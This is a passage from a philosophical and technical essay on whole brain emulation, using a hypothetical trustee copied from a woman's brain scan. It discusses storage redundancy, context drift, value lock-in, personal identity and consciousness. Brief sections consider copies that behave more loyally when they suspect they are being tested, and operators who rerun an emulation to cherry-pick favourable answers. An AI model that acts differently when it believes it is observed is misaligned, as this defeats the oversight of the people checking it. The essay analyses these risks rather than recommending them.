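Hanson also argues that ems would eventually wear out, because brains and other complex systems become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings. Within a few subjective centuries, he expects, an em could no longer compete with younger ones. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he put the working life of a typical em at roughly one subjective century. A retired em can run very slowly, which costs little, but one that can't earn enough to pay for its hardware "dies" when someone erases it, according to the summary of his view in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*.

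This matters for a trustee that is supposed to last. In the process Hanson describes, learning itself makes the mind rigid, even if the software has no faults and no neurons die.

Lemire disagrees, and thinks an artificial mind could go on learning almost forever. He points out that people lose neurons and important hormones in old age, and their brains become inflamed. An artificial mind would avoid this physical damage. He also denies that updates wear software out. Programmers have been patching Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, since the 1990s. By 2015 it had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 contributors, and Lemire considers it far more flexible than the original version. He credits modularity, where each part of the code does its own job. If a phone has no sound, the fault is probably in a sound driver a few thousand lines long, and a programmer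 can fix it without understanding the rest. Lemire thinks brains have a similar structure, since a stroke can take away someone's sight but leave her able to walk.

Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?* by distinguishing content from architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest of a system, and architecture is everything else. The more content a system holds, the harder its architecture is to change. He thinks Lemire's examples lasted because their core architecture suited a stable problem and nobody had to replace it. When a new environment needs a different architecture, people mostly have to start over.

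In the woman's case, content might include which cousin is careless with money. Her idea of what a family is would be closer to architecture, because many of her other opinions depend on it. If the law came to treat emulations as heirs, the trustee would have to revise that idea and eighty years of judgments about who deserves what.

The evidence can't settle the dispute yet, because every old person has both a lot of experience and an old brain, and it is hard to tell which of them makes people rigid. A reader who commented on Hanson's post argued that older scientists resist new theories because their memory and energy decline and most of what they know is worth more under the old theory, so metaphors about rot aren't needed. Emulations would allow a cleaner experiment than any on human beings. Researchers could run the same mind for a subjective century with and without the physical effects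 of ageing, then compare how well the two versions learned something new.

The family would face a decision whether Hanson or Lemire is right. If Hanson is right, a trustee that grows rigid after 200 years hasn't drifted, because the woman would also have grown rigid if she had lived that long in good health. Adjusting its brain to keep it flexible would make it a better trustee but a less accurate model of her. If Lemire is right, the trustee stays flexible only because the modellers left out the ageing of her brain, as the makers of Egan's fictional jewel did. The family would then have to decide whether that ageing was part of how she would have developed or an illness the emulation is better off without.

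In Hanson's economy, employers avoid the problem by going back to younger versions of their workers. An em could afford to save an archive copy of itself at least every five subjective minutes, so an employer could replace a worker who had grown rigid with a much younger copy of the same person, provided that copy had survived intact.

### Why storage is the easy part

Suppose the woman's snapshot takes 10¹⁶ bits, or 1.25 petabytes. This is about twenty times Zheng and Meister's figure for storing the strengths of all the synapses in a human brain. Suppose also that each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of flipping each year, independently of the others. A single copy would then gain about 10¹⁰ errors a year.

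The clinic can keep several copies and compare them once a year. For each bit, the software takes the value that most copies hold and writes it to all of them. With three copies, the result is wrong only if the same bit has flipped in at least two. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of an error is about 3p², where p is the chance that the bit flips in any one copy during the year. With five copies, the bit must have flipped in at least three. There are ten ways to choose three copies from five, so the chance is about 10p³.

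| Number of copies | Chance of a wrong bit after one year | Expected errors per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 10⁻⁶ | 10 billion |
| 3 | 3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹² | 30,000 |
| 5 | 10p³ = 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.1 |
| 7 | 35p⁴ = 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00000035 |

Five copies would gain one error every ten years, and seven would gain one about every three million years. More frequent repairs also help. If the clinic compared five copies every month, it could expect one error in about 1,400 years.

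The calculation holds only if the errors are independent. A fire could destroy all five copies if they were in one building, and a bug in the repair software could write the same mistake to each of them. The collapse of the organisation that looks after the files is probably a greater danger than disk failure. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. Five organisations in different countries could replace one another's losses, unless the same war ended them all. Hanson similarly argues that ems that retire to very slow speeds could last for a very long time, but only if their civilisation survives.

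Majority voting protects a file because every copy should contain the same bits as it did last year, but a running emulation's state, X(t), should change whenever it learns something. If five copies of the woman lived separately for a year, their differing bits would include everything each had learned alone, and a majority vote would erase it.

The operators could instead run five emulations in step, with identical inputs and identical random numbers, and take a vote after every time step. This would catch a flipped bit before chaos could amplify it, but not an error in the learning rule, because all five would follow the same rule. If the rule made them a little more suspicious each year, they would all change in the same way and every vote would be unanimous. The clinic has the correct state for the snapshot on file, x(0) from the Monday, but it has no record of what the correct state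 would be in the eightieth year.

### How a snapshot goes out of date

A perfectly preserved snapshot still becomes less useful as the world changes. The short story "Lena" by qntm, written as an encyclopedia article, imagines this happening to MMAcevedo, the first brain scan that anyone could run, made in 2031 from a neurology graduate, Miguel Acevedo. As *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) summarises the story, people copy the scan and put it to work for decades, but from the early 2060s it performs worse because it knows nothing of the technology and politics of the years since the scan. The story calls this "context drift".

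By 2075, even MMAcevedo's English and Spanish are out of date, so users have to give it instructions in the language of the 2030s. If the languages changed much further, users might have to communicate with pictures. Users also lie to it, because it works best if it believes that the year is 2033 and that Acevedo is still alive. Learning the true date harms its mental health.

Context drift is almost the reverse of drift in a running emulation, because the file stays the same while the world changes. Mercator notes that qntm meant the story to be about dehumanisation and automation, so it isn't a technical forecast. But language models already show the basic effect. In 2023, a friend of Mercator's asked Snapchat's chatbot who ruled England, and it named Queen Elizabeth II, who had died the previous September.

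Briefing can bring a snapshot up to date, but the briefings get longer. Suppose a company starts the woman's snapshot, lets it work for a while, and resets it to the Monday state every 30 days so that it can't drift. Suppose also that a new run needs one day of briefing for each year since the scan. After t years, each run has this many days left for work:

30 − t

After ten years, the copy spends ten of its 30 days being briefed and works for the other 20. After 15 years, briefing takes half its time, and after 27 years, it leaves only three days for work. After 30 years, briefing takes all 30 days, and the company resets the copy just as it catches up.

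The company could reset the copy less often. With 300 days between resets, the copy could still do some work until the 300th year, but it would have ten times as long to change during each run. The one-day-per-year assumption is also only a guess. A trustee could skip most of the news, but it would have to learn a new language, which takes much longer than a few weeks.

A better method is to save the copy after each briefing. Once a year, the company starts the snapshot, gives it one day of news, and stores the result as the new snapshot. After 300 years, the latest version has lived through only 300 days since the Monday. This leaves very little time for a faulty learning rule to do harm, and no briefing takes more than a day. But those 300 days contain only briefings, so whoever wrote them decided everything the woman knows about the three centuries, and she has no other experience of that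 time to check them against.

Hanson expects ems to do most of their work in a related way, through "spurs". A spur is a copy that an em makes at the start of a working day and that ends or retires when the day is over. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the em learns nothing from the tasks they do. Brunet describes a "delegate", a short-lived copy that does one task and writes a brief report before it ends, so that its original can learn a little from the work.

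With the original dead, each delegate would have to leave notes for the next. If the trustee were a series of month-long delegates that each left a page, there would be 600 pages to read after fifty years. Someone could condense them, but Brunet argues that even a good report conveys only outcomes and lessons, not the history that produced them. A new delegate might read that a certain cousin is unreliable about money, but with no memory of the dinner at which he explained where the money had gone, it might well lend to him again.

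Resets could also make a copy less careful. Brunet suspects this of any copy whose losses someone can undo, and he proposes an experiment with four groups to find the cause. Half of the copies would believe that their operators can reset them, and half would not. Within each half, the operators would actually undo the consequences of events for only some copies. He predicts that belief will make the difference, because a backup that a copy doesn't know about can't affect what it does. If he is right, the company could avoid the problem by lying to the woman, as MMAcevedo's users do. But a trustee who believes it is still the week after the Monday will ask why her brother hasn't called, and she can't make sensible decisions about a house that is eighty years older than she thinks.

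### Using stored minds to hold values steady

Some writers see the same tools as a way to make values last. *AGI and lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any mental work people can, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly far into the future. The paper argues that AGI would also make it possible to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

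Past institutions have struggled to stay faithful to their founders' wishes. The founders of a state can't anticipate much in a constitution of a few thousand words, and after they die, successors with their own interests interpret it. Stored minds could remove both weaknesses. A mind holds far more detail about what someone wanted than any document, and redundant storage can keep it intact. If officials can't agree on what the founders would have wanted, they can run a stored founder and ask. If a running mind's values have changed, its operators can restore it from an earlier copy. If the officials are themselves AI systems, they needn't age, die or hand power to a less committed generation.

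Finnveden and colleagues describe what would be feasible, which doesn't make it likely or desirable. Other work on the subject is less developed. Karnofsky, who raised the possibility in his essays on digital people, lists lock-in as a weak point of his own case in *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes. He calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Consulting a stored mind needn't alter it, because a temporary copy can answer each question. Hanson describes a sealed computer, which he calls a "safe", that returns a single bit. One em puts a temporary copy of itself into the safe with a temporary copy of somebody else, explains everything it knows, and lets the other copy answer yes or no. Both copies then end, so no secrets get out. The trust could do this with the Monday snapshot. A copy of the current trustee would spend a month explaining the wiring, the debts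 and the quarrels to a copy of the woman from the Monday, and the safe would return only her answer, "sell" or "keep".

**New situations.** The bit would be most useful for questions that the woman could have understood on the Monday. Some later questions would have no answer in her values. Suppose three hundred emulations of her relatives claim a share of the house, and some are copies of one another. The Monday woman has never considered whether two copies of a nephew count as one nephew or two. She would form a view during the briefing, and a different briefing might have led her to a different one. Her answer would then depend more on the institution's choice of briefing than on her values.

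The trust could measure how serious this was by briefing a hundred copies in different ways, varying the order of the facts and using advocates for each side. If 95 gave the same answer, the briefing probably mattered little. If they split 55 to 45, her values on the Monday didn't settle the question, and honest officials would have to say so.

**Disagreement among copies.** A majority vote among copies of a person can hide her uncertainty. The storage software can use a vote because a stored bit has a right answer, but copies of a person can disagree because she was undecided. Suppose that after a full briefing she would choose to sell the house 60% of the time and keep it 40% of the time. If the trust asks one copy, it will sell 60% of the time, as she would. If it asks 101 independent copies and follows the majority, it will sell about 98% of the time. Losing her hesitation in this way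 might be much more dangerous if the copies were in charge of a state than if they were in charge of a house.

A unanimous vote among a hundred copies of the woman can also mislead, because they all have her blind spots. If she has always underestimated her brother, every copy will too. A hundred different advisers who agreed would at least have reached their view from different starting points.

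Copies that have lived separately for decades pose a harder problem, because each has some claim to speak for her. One may have spent fifty years on the family's affairs and another fifty years in a laboratory. The institution could treat the Monday snapshot as the only authority, but that version knows the least. In Hanson's economy, the copies of one person form a "clan" that trusts its members more than people today trust their families. He expects clans to protect their unity by keeping members from arguing or competing, which manages disagreement without resolving it.

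Someone has to decide when a mind has changed so much that it needs restoring. If the running trustee decides, it can judge its new values to be an improvement and keep them. If the Monday snapshot decides, it relies on a briefing that the trustee writes. If the company that owns the computers decides, it can reset the trustee for disagreeing and leave it alone for agreeing, so the values that last will be the company's.

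A company that wanted the house could mislead the family without tampering with the file. It could start the Monday snapshot twenty times and discard the runs in which she refused to sell. Because she wavers one time in ten, the company would have an 88% chance of getting at least one run in which she wavered, and it could then show the family a true recording of that run. To prevent this, the family would need a log of every run, kept by someone other than the company. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their own copying for similar reasons.

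Copies that know about resets may also hide what they think. Hanson suggests that ems would agree to live in occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality. They would then suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happened, and so be especially loyal and reliable at those times. An operator might welcome that, but a family checking whether the trustee's values had changed would learn little if the trustee treated every strange question as a test.

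Small changes can also add up across a series of checks. Suppose each trustee serves for a year and approves its successor if their values differ by no more than 1% on some agreed scale. After a century, the trustee's values could differ from the first trustee's by 100%, even if every approval was correct. Comparing each new trustee with the original snapshot would limit the total difference to 1%. The snapshot is therefore much more useful as a fixed point of comparison than as a source of detailed instructions, at least for values the institution can test without a long briefing.

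Finnveden and colleagues' argument holds up against these objections better than it may seem to. Most of them show that stored minds might fail to preserve what the woman really valued, but not that the result would be unstable. An institution that always asked the same snapshot, with the same briefing method and the same voting rule, could keep enforcing the answers for a very long time, even if many of them were accidents of the method and the values it locked in weren't hers.

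### The case for letting people change

If the woman had lived, she would have changed her mind because she had learned what the house cost and what it was for. A reset system would have treated that change as a malfunction and restored the values she held on Monday, replacing her opinion with a less informed one.

The same is true of societies, with more at stake. If the rulers of 1800 could have stored their minds to be consulted forever, most would have preserved opinions about slavery and the status of women that few people would now defend. We have no reason to think that the first people with access to this technology will be free of comparable mistakes.

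Hanson argues that people overrate the role of moral progress in changing values, and that new attitudes come more from adapting to new circumstances. In an economy of copies, those circumstances could include a company that keeps the 10% of workers who complain least. Values would then change quickly, and not because anyone had thought of a good argument. A person who expected that future might reasonably want some protection from it.

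The most defensible arrangement is probably to let a stored mind object to decisions but not overrule them. Before any major decision, the trust could start the Monday snapshot, brief it, record its reasons, and publish them beside the trustee's. If the two disagreed widely, the trustee would have to explain what it had learned since that Monday that justified the change. If it could point to the roofs and the quarrels, the family could accept that its views had developed. If it could give no reason, or if other copies with the same experiences hadn't changed in the same way, the family would have reason to look for a fault in the software. No copy could reset another merely for changing its mind.

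She could also settle part of the question herself before the scan. She might ask the trust to protect her concern for the family and let her views on property change freely, or to start a younger copy if the trustee ever became cruel. Such instructions would be easy to store for a thousand years, but they would reflect what she thought on the Monday, before she had found out which of her opinions she would be glad to lose.

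## Whether a copy or an emulation is the same person

If a stored mind looked after the woman's house for a thousand years, she might have lived all that time, or she might have died at the start and been replaced by a very good stand-in. Fidelity tests can't settle which happened, because they measure only how much the emulation resembles her. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, uses billiard balls to explain the difference between resemblance and identity. Two white balls can be qualitatively identical (exactly alike) without being numerically identical (one and the same ball), and a white ball painted red is still the same ball. Likewise, an exact copy of the woman could be somebody else, while the woman herself is still the same person after ten years of roofs and hospital visits, though her opinions have changed.

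The woman in the scanner wants to know whether she will wake up in the computer, which is the question behind Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6c. Her brother wants her advice, so he mainly needs the emulation to resemble her.

### Three accounts of personal identity

On what Parfit calls the physical criterion, the woman continues to exist as long as enough of her brain survives to be the brain of a living person. By this criterion, no emulation could be her, however faithful.

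The psychological criterion depends instead on connections such as remembering yesterday's lunch, acting on an intention formed last week, or still holding an old belief. Few such connections link a woman of sixty directly to herself at twenty, but each day of her life has many connections with the day before. These form an overlapping chain, which Parfit calls psychological continuity. He suggests that a link in the chain is strong enough if it has at least half as many connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next.

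The continuity must also have the right kind of cause. The narrow version of the psychological criterion requires the normal cause, which involves the continued existence of the same brain. Wider versions accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all, so a scan could qualify. The philosopher Olson points out that hopes of surviving in a computer usually rest on the psychological criterion.

Both criteria exclude branching. If two later people were each continuous with the woman, she couldn't be both of them, because one person can't be two people. Robert Nozick proposed a different solution in 1981, the closest-continuer theory. As *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) summarises it, a person survives as whichever later candidate is most closely related to her, within certain limits.

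### A snapshot run while the original lives

Parfit imagines a machine that sends people to Mars. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell and destroys the body, and a replicator on Mars builds an exact replica from new matter. In his Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves the traveller's body intact but damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days. He talks over a video link to his replica, who loves the traveller's wife and promises to look after the traveller's children and finish his book. The replica seems to be a different person, since he feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. Most people would think the traveller's prospects almost as bad as ordinary death.

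Parfit accepts that the replica is someone else but thinks this matters much less than it seems. One of his reasons is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace some of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. If they replace a few, the patient who wakes up is clearly Parfit. If they destroy his whole body and build a replica of Garbo, the patient clearly isn't. If identity were all or nothing, a few cells somewhere in between would make the difference between his living and dying, which he finds very hard to believe. He concludes that in the middle of the range, it is an "empty question" whether the patient is him, because someone who knew every fact about the cells and the memories would have nothing left to find out.

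Parfit thinks that what matters in survival is Relation R, which *What Matters in Survival* defines as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. A traveller who is destroyed and replicated has this relation to his replica, so on this view his prospects are about as good as ordinary survival. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) admits that he would find this hard to believe in the traveller's place. He adds that it also means ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated.

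Suppose the traveller committed a serious crime, and a judge gives his replica a life sentence because the replica has the criminal's memories and character. The replica protests that he didn't exist at the time. Most people would side with him, but if identity consists only of such connections, it is hard to say what he lacks that would make him guilty. Parfit suggests that people who accept his view might conclude that nobody ever deserves punishment. Readers who find that unacceptable may reject his view for that reason.

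*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that the usual reason for wanting to live on in a computer conflicts with the usual reason for thinking it possible. The first makes sense only if identity is a deep fact beyond any physical or psychological pattern, and the second only if there is no such fact. Parfit's work suggests a partial way out, because people also care about the future for reasons other than their own survival. If the woman wants someone sensible to look after her brother, that person doesn't have to be her, and a faithful emulation might do it well.

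Chalmers uses a similar case in an argument that a person doesn't survive a destructive scan. If a man called Dave and his upload both exist, it is natural to think that the upload isn't Dave. Destroying Dave's body makes no difference to the upload, so the upload isn't Dave in that case either. A closest-continuer theorist can reply that the upload becomes Dave when his body is destroyed, because it is then the closest remaining candidate. But then whether the woman's copy is the woman could depend on whether a hospital in another city saved her body. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to say that Dave splits, and that both successors have what matters in survival even if neither is identical to him. He doesn't have a settled view himself.

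Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, argues that after a harmless scan, the original has no better claim than the upload to be the woman who was scanned. A common objection is that she would find herself still in her own body, so the upload must be a mere copy. Wiley replies that this assumes its conclusion, because it uses "she" for the woman on the scanner bed and ignores the one who finds herself in the computer. Both remember lying down, and neither notices a break. The upload's sudden change of scene doesn't show that she is a different person, since people survive being carried to another room while asleep. If the woman on the bed wore a virtual-reality headset and the upload woke in a virtual copy of the scanning room, neither could tell from her senses which one she was.

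Wiley also denies that identity needs an unbroken stream of consciousness. He points to patients whose brains show little or no activity during deep hypothermia, yet whom everyone treats as the same people when they wake. His argument holds even if some brain activity continues, because it requires only a gap in experience.

He himself thinks that a person is a pattern, like Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, and that the scan produces a second instance of it. The two instances soon become different people, and each has an equal claim to have been the woman on Monday. He thinks the question of which one she will become is badly formed.

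This is a good answer to people who appeal to the stream of consciousness. It is much weaker against the physical criterion, which the paper mostly leaves to other work, since the woman on the bed still has the old brain. Treating people as patterns also raises a problem. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. Wiley accepts that a person can have several instances, but he also holds that such patterns exist eternally, whether or not anything instantiates them. The woman's pattern would then exist even if nobody had scanned her, so she can't be hoping for its existence when she hopes to survive.

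The family would also have to decide which of the two women owns her share of the house. Chalmers thinks it natural that the original keeps the possessions and the friends. If Wiley is right, a court could still give the share to the woman on the bed for convenience, but she couldn't claim it on the grounds that she alone had paid for the roofs.

### A snapshot run after death

If the clinic started the copy only after the woman died, their lives would never overlap, but the copy might still have missed whatever she lived through after the scan.

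The years the file spends in storage after her death matter least, because she doesn't live through them. Parfit mentions a gold watch that lies in pieces at a repairer's for a month and is still the same watch afterwards. Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma, and optimists about uploading can make the same comparison for a scan made at death.

The woman lives through any time between her scan and her death. Parfit had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half of it. During that half-hour, he had a psychological past but no psychological future, like the traveller with the damaged heart. Hardly anyone would say the pills had killed him. If the woman died half an hour after her scan, her copy would have lost about as much as he did.

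If she died ten years after the scan, the copy would know nothing of the new roofs or of her father's last illness. The copy would be more like someone with severe amnesia, who has to learn from her brother that she nursed their father, than like someone waking from a coma, because the woman herself was awake and active during those years. On the physical criterion, a patient with amnesia is the same person because she still has her brain, but the copy has only the memories from before the scan.

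On Parfit's view, the loss is a matter of degree. The dying woman shares a childhood and much of her character with the copy, but not the last ten years. She therefore has less reason to care about its future as her own than she had on the Monday, and she would have much more reason to care about a copy made from a week-old scan. Whether the copy is strictly her may be an empty question, just as Parfit thinks it is empty to ask whether a club that restarts after several years, with the same name and rules, is the old club or a new one just like it.

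Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* gives a reason to think that even a scan made at death couldn't bring the person back. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled away and someone put all the original matter back in the same arrangement, the result would be a replica. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its later ones. An ordinary statue is here today because it was here yesterday, but the rebuilt one is here because somebody built it. A watch that has been taken apart and reassembled seems different because its parts remained intact. A scan preserves neither the parts nor the whole, so by this standard it is closer to the rebuilt statue.

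### Replacing the brain gradually

Chalmers thinks people have the best chance of surviving if their brains are replaced gradually. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that work exactly the same way. He would presumably still be Dave after the first month. If none of the later operations ends his life, he is still Dave after 100 months, when no biological brain is left. Anyone who disagrees has to say that one small replacement killed him or that he died gradually. But the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, and people don't think this kills them.

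If Dave stayed awake throughout, his consciousness could also continue from moment to moment, which Chalmers considers an extremely strong basis for saying that the same person continues. Chalmers then imagines the process taking hours, minutes and finally seconds, and finds it hard to see why replacing everything at once should be different in principle. He would still hesitate before a destructive scan.

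Gradual replacement avoids both difficulties with snapshots because it never creates a second woman who could claim to be the first, or a file that is missing years of her life.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, deny that gradual replacement makes survival any likelier than scan-and-copy does. They assume that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and compare both with an intermediate case in which machines replace every neuron at the same instant. They argue that scanning a brain and building the artificial one across the room differs from this case mainly in distance. But each replacement neuron also sits perhaps 10 to 100 microns from the old one, because the two can't occupy the same spot. Over billions of neurons, these distances add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres.

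Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Even gradual replacement over 100 days would require machines to replace about 10,000 neurons every second. Wiley and Koene see no reasonable place to set a cut-off for distance or speed, and they can't make sense of the idea that a slightly faster procedure would preserve slightly less of someone.

Weber replies that speed does matter for ordinary objects. A tree can survive the gradual replacement of its cells, but instantly destroying and replacing them all would produce a new tree. Speed matters because it affects immanent causation. During gradual replacement, the old parts that remain help to cause what the whole does next, whereas instant replacement leaves no old parts to do this. Weber also points out that many differences, each too small to matter, can add up to one that does.

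This is a strong reply to the claim that identical products must have the same status, since a forgery identical to the original painting is still a forgery. It is less clear why the woman should care. If both procedures leave someone with her memories and plans, either would give her what Parfit thinks matters.

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider also see no great difference between the two procedures, but they are pessimistic about both. Wiley and Koene quote their objection that the person would have to move from the brain to the computer in an instant, without crossing the space between. Wiley and Koene answer that minds have no location, so nothing has to travel, and that gradual replacement involves jumps too. Their answer works only if a person isn't a particular physical object. Someone who thinks a person is such an object could accept that a neuron's function can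 jump and still say that the woman stayed with her brain tissue.

She could survive the replacement and still drift away from the person she would have been without it, just as people survive illnesses that change their character.

### An emulation that corrections keep overwriting

A tracked emulation runs alongside the living woman for years, as the replica does in the Branch-Line Case, but corrections keep the two from growing apart. Whether it has a life of its own depends partly on how much of its state survives each correction. With a Kalman gain of 0.25, as in the example of the woman's tired answer, each correction leaves three-quarters of any difference between her and the emulation, so about 3% remains after twelve monthly corrections (0.75¹²). A thought the instruments couldn't detect might last much longer.

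Suppose the emulation is conscious and forms a wish to learn the piano, which the woman doesn't share. The next correction removes the wish. Like Parfit after his sleeping pill, the emulation has had an experience that no later version of it will remember. The loss seems slight if corrections come every hour, but a yearly correction could erase much of what a conscious being has lived through, and the clinic would then have a moral reason to stop. The emulation might not notice that it had a separate life until the corrections ended, as happens with the device in Egan's story.

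When the woman's body dies, each account has a different implication:

| Account | Does she survive in the tracked emulation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical criterion | No | Her brain is dead |
| Narrow psychological criterion | No | The continuity didn't come from the continued existence of her brain |
| Wide psychological criterion | Probably not | She and the emulation existed at the same time, so the continuity branched |
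| Closest continuer | Yes, if the emulation is close enough to her | Her body is no longer a candidate |
| Wiley's branching identity | Yes, if it has her memories | One of two equal branches continues |
| Parfit's Relation R | She keeps much of what matters, whether or not it is her | Many psychological connections continue |

Under the wide psychological criterion, whether she survives could depend, oddly, on when the emulation first ran. Suppose the clinic had only stored its measurements and first ran the emulation after her death, starting from her final state. Nothing would have branched, so she might survive in it. If the emulation had already been running the day before she died, she wouldn't survive in it, even if it were in exactly the same state. Parfit would take this as further evidence that identity isn't what matters.

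Close tracking can't settle which account is right, because it shows only that the emulation resembles her. A mirror image follows her movements, but nobody thinks she would survive in it. Even if two minds match perfectly, the match doesn't show what caused it. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. His companion shouted just before the fall, and later tells him what the shout was. Years afterward, the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, but this isn't a real memory, because it comes from what his companion told him.

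If the clinic saw on video that the woman had dinner with her brother and wrote a matching memory into the emulation, that memory would have the same fault. A correction that copied the changes in her synapses would come closer to real memory, but it still wouldn't count as real memory under the narrow criterion.

Weber's account of causation also counts against survival through tracking. The present state of a heavily corrected emulation is caused mainly by the woman's state and only slightly by its own earlier state. This makes the emulation less of a continuing thing in its own right, but it doesn't make it part of her. The case for counting it as part of her would be stronger if her brain also relied on it for some of its work, as a brain relies on its new neurons during gradual replacement.

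Corrections can hide a poor update rule, so an emulation that matched her almost exactly on the day she died could, within a year, be unlike anyone she might have become. Relation R would be strong at first and then weaken much faster than it does in an ordinary life. If Parfit is right, how much of her survives depends more on how well the emulation develops once the corrections stop than on how closely it tracked her before. On Schechtman's person-life view, it would also depend on whether her family kept treating the emulation as her.

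### Whether the emulation would be conscious

Most of these accounts offer the woman little if the emulation has no experiences. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a wiring diagram is enough to produce them. Drugs can make people calm or excited, probably without changing any connections, and in roundworms neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse. A copy built from the wiring alone might have an energetic woman's memories but be what Mandelbaum calls a "sickly sloth". He thinks what it is like to be someone has some bearing on who she is, so such a copy might not be her.

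This is a good objection to copying only the wiring, but Sandberg and Bostrom already expected an emulation to need neuromodulators. Mandelbaum replies that the more detail an emulation needs, the further away it is. That may well be true, but it concerns when emulation might arrive, not who the emulation would be.

The biological theory of consciousness, which Ned Block defends, would be a more serious problem. It holds that experience depends on the particular biological machinery of the brain, so if it is true, no program could be conscious. Block's evidence includes an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They seem to see all twelve. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in total, but if the experimenter then picks a row, they can report three or four from that row, whichever it is. Block concludes that people experience more than they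 can report, which is hard to explain if being conscious of something just means that it is available to other mental processes. Mandelbaum claims only that the theory remains a serious possibility.

Chalmers answers with a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace the parts of Dave's brain with silicon. If silicon couldn't support consciousness, Dave's experience would have to vanish when surgeons replaced one tiny part, or fade while he went on insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very implausible. The weakness of this argument is that the new parts behave exactly like the old ones, so Dave would say the same words whether or not he was still conscious, and his insistence is no evidence that he is. But anyone who holds the biological theory has to accept that people could be badly wrong about their own experience.

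### What people who preserve brains expect

In their 2025 survey of people who work in biostasis, McKenzie and colleagues asked whether whole brain emulation, done as well as possible, would be genuine revival with continuity of experience. Of the 22 respondents, 16 (73%) at least leaned towards yes, including 13 who mostly or fully expected that it would be. Five (23%) at least leaned towards no, including four who mostly or fully expected that it wouldn't be. One was unsure.

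The sample is small and far from random. The researchers invited 46 people, found through a biostasis conference and professional networks. If everyone who didn't reply had leaned against, the share in favour would have been 35%. Even if the 22 respondents had been a random sample, the range would be roughly 52% to 87%. People who thought that emulation was the only hope for a preserved brain, and that it was death, might never have joined the field. Respondents with no interest in biostasis for themselves could answer as they imagined someone else would, so some answers may be guesses. The survey also didn't ask for reasons or cover tracked emulations.

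Other groups are less optimistic. McKenzie and colleagues cite one survey in which about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter, and another in which 40.1% of philosophers considered teletransportation death and 35.2% considered it survival. Chalmers cites an earlier survey, from 2009, in which 31% chose death and 38% chose survival. The answers depended heavily on people's theories of personal identity. Philosophers who favoured a psychological account chose survival over death by 67% to 22%, while those who favoured a biological account chose death over survival by 70% to 12%.

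Asking the emulation wouldn't settle whether it is the same person. One of the biostasis respondents observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would, by definition, still be enthusiastic, and that a sceptic's emulation would probably be distressed to learn what it was. If the woman had believed before the scan that she would survive it, her emulation would tell her brother that she had survived. That answer would be evidence only that the clinic had copied her beliefs.
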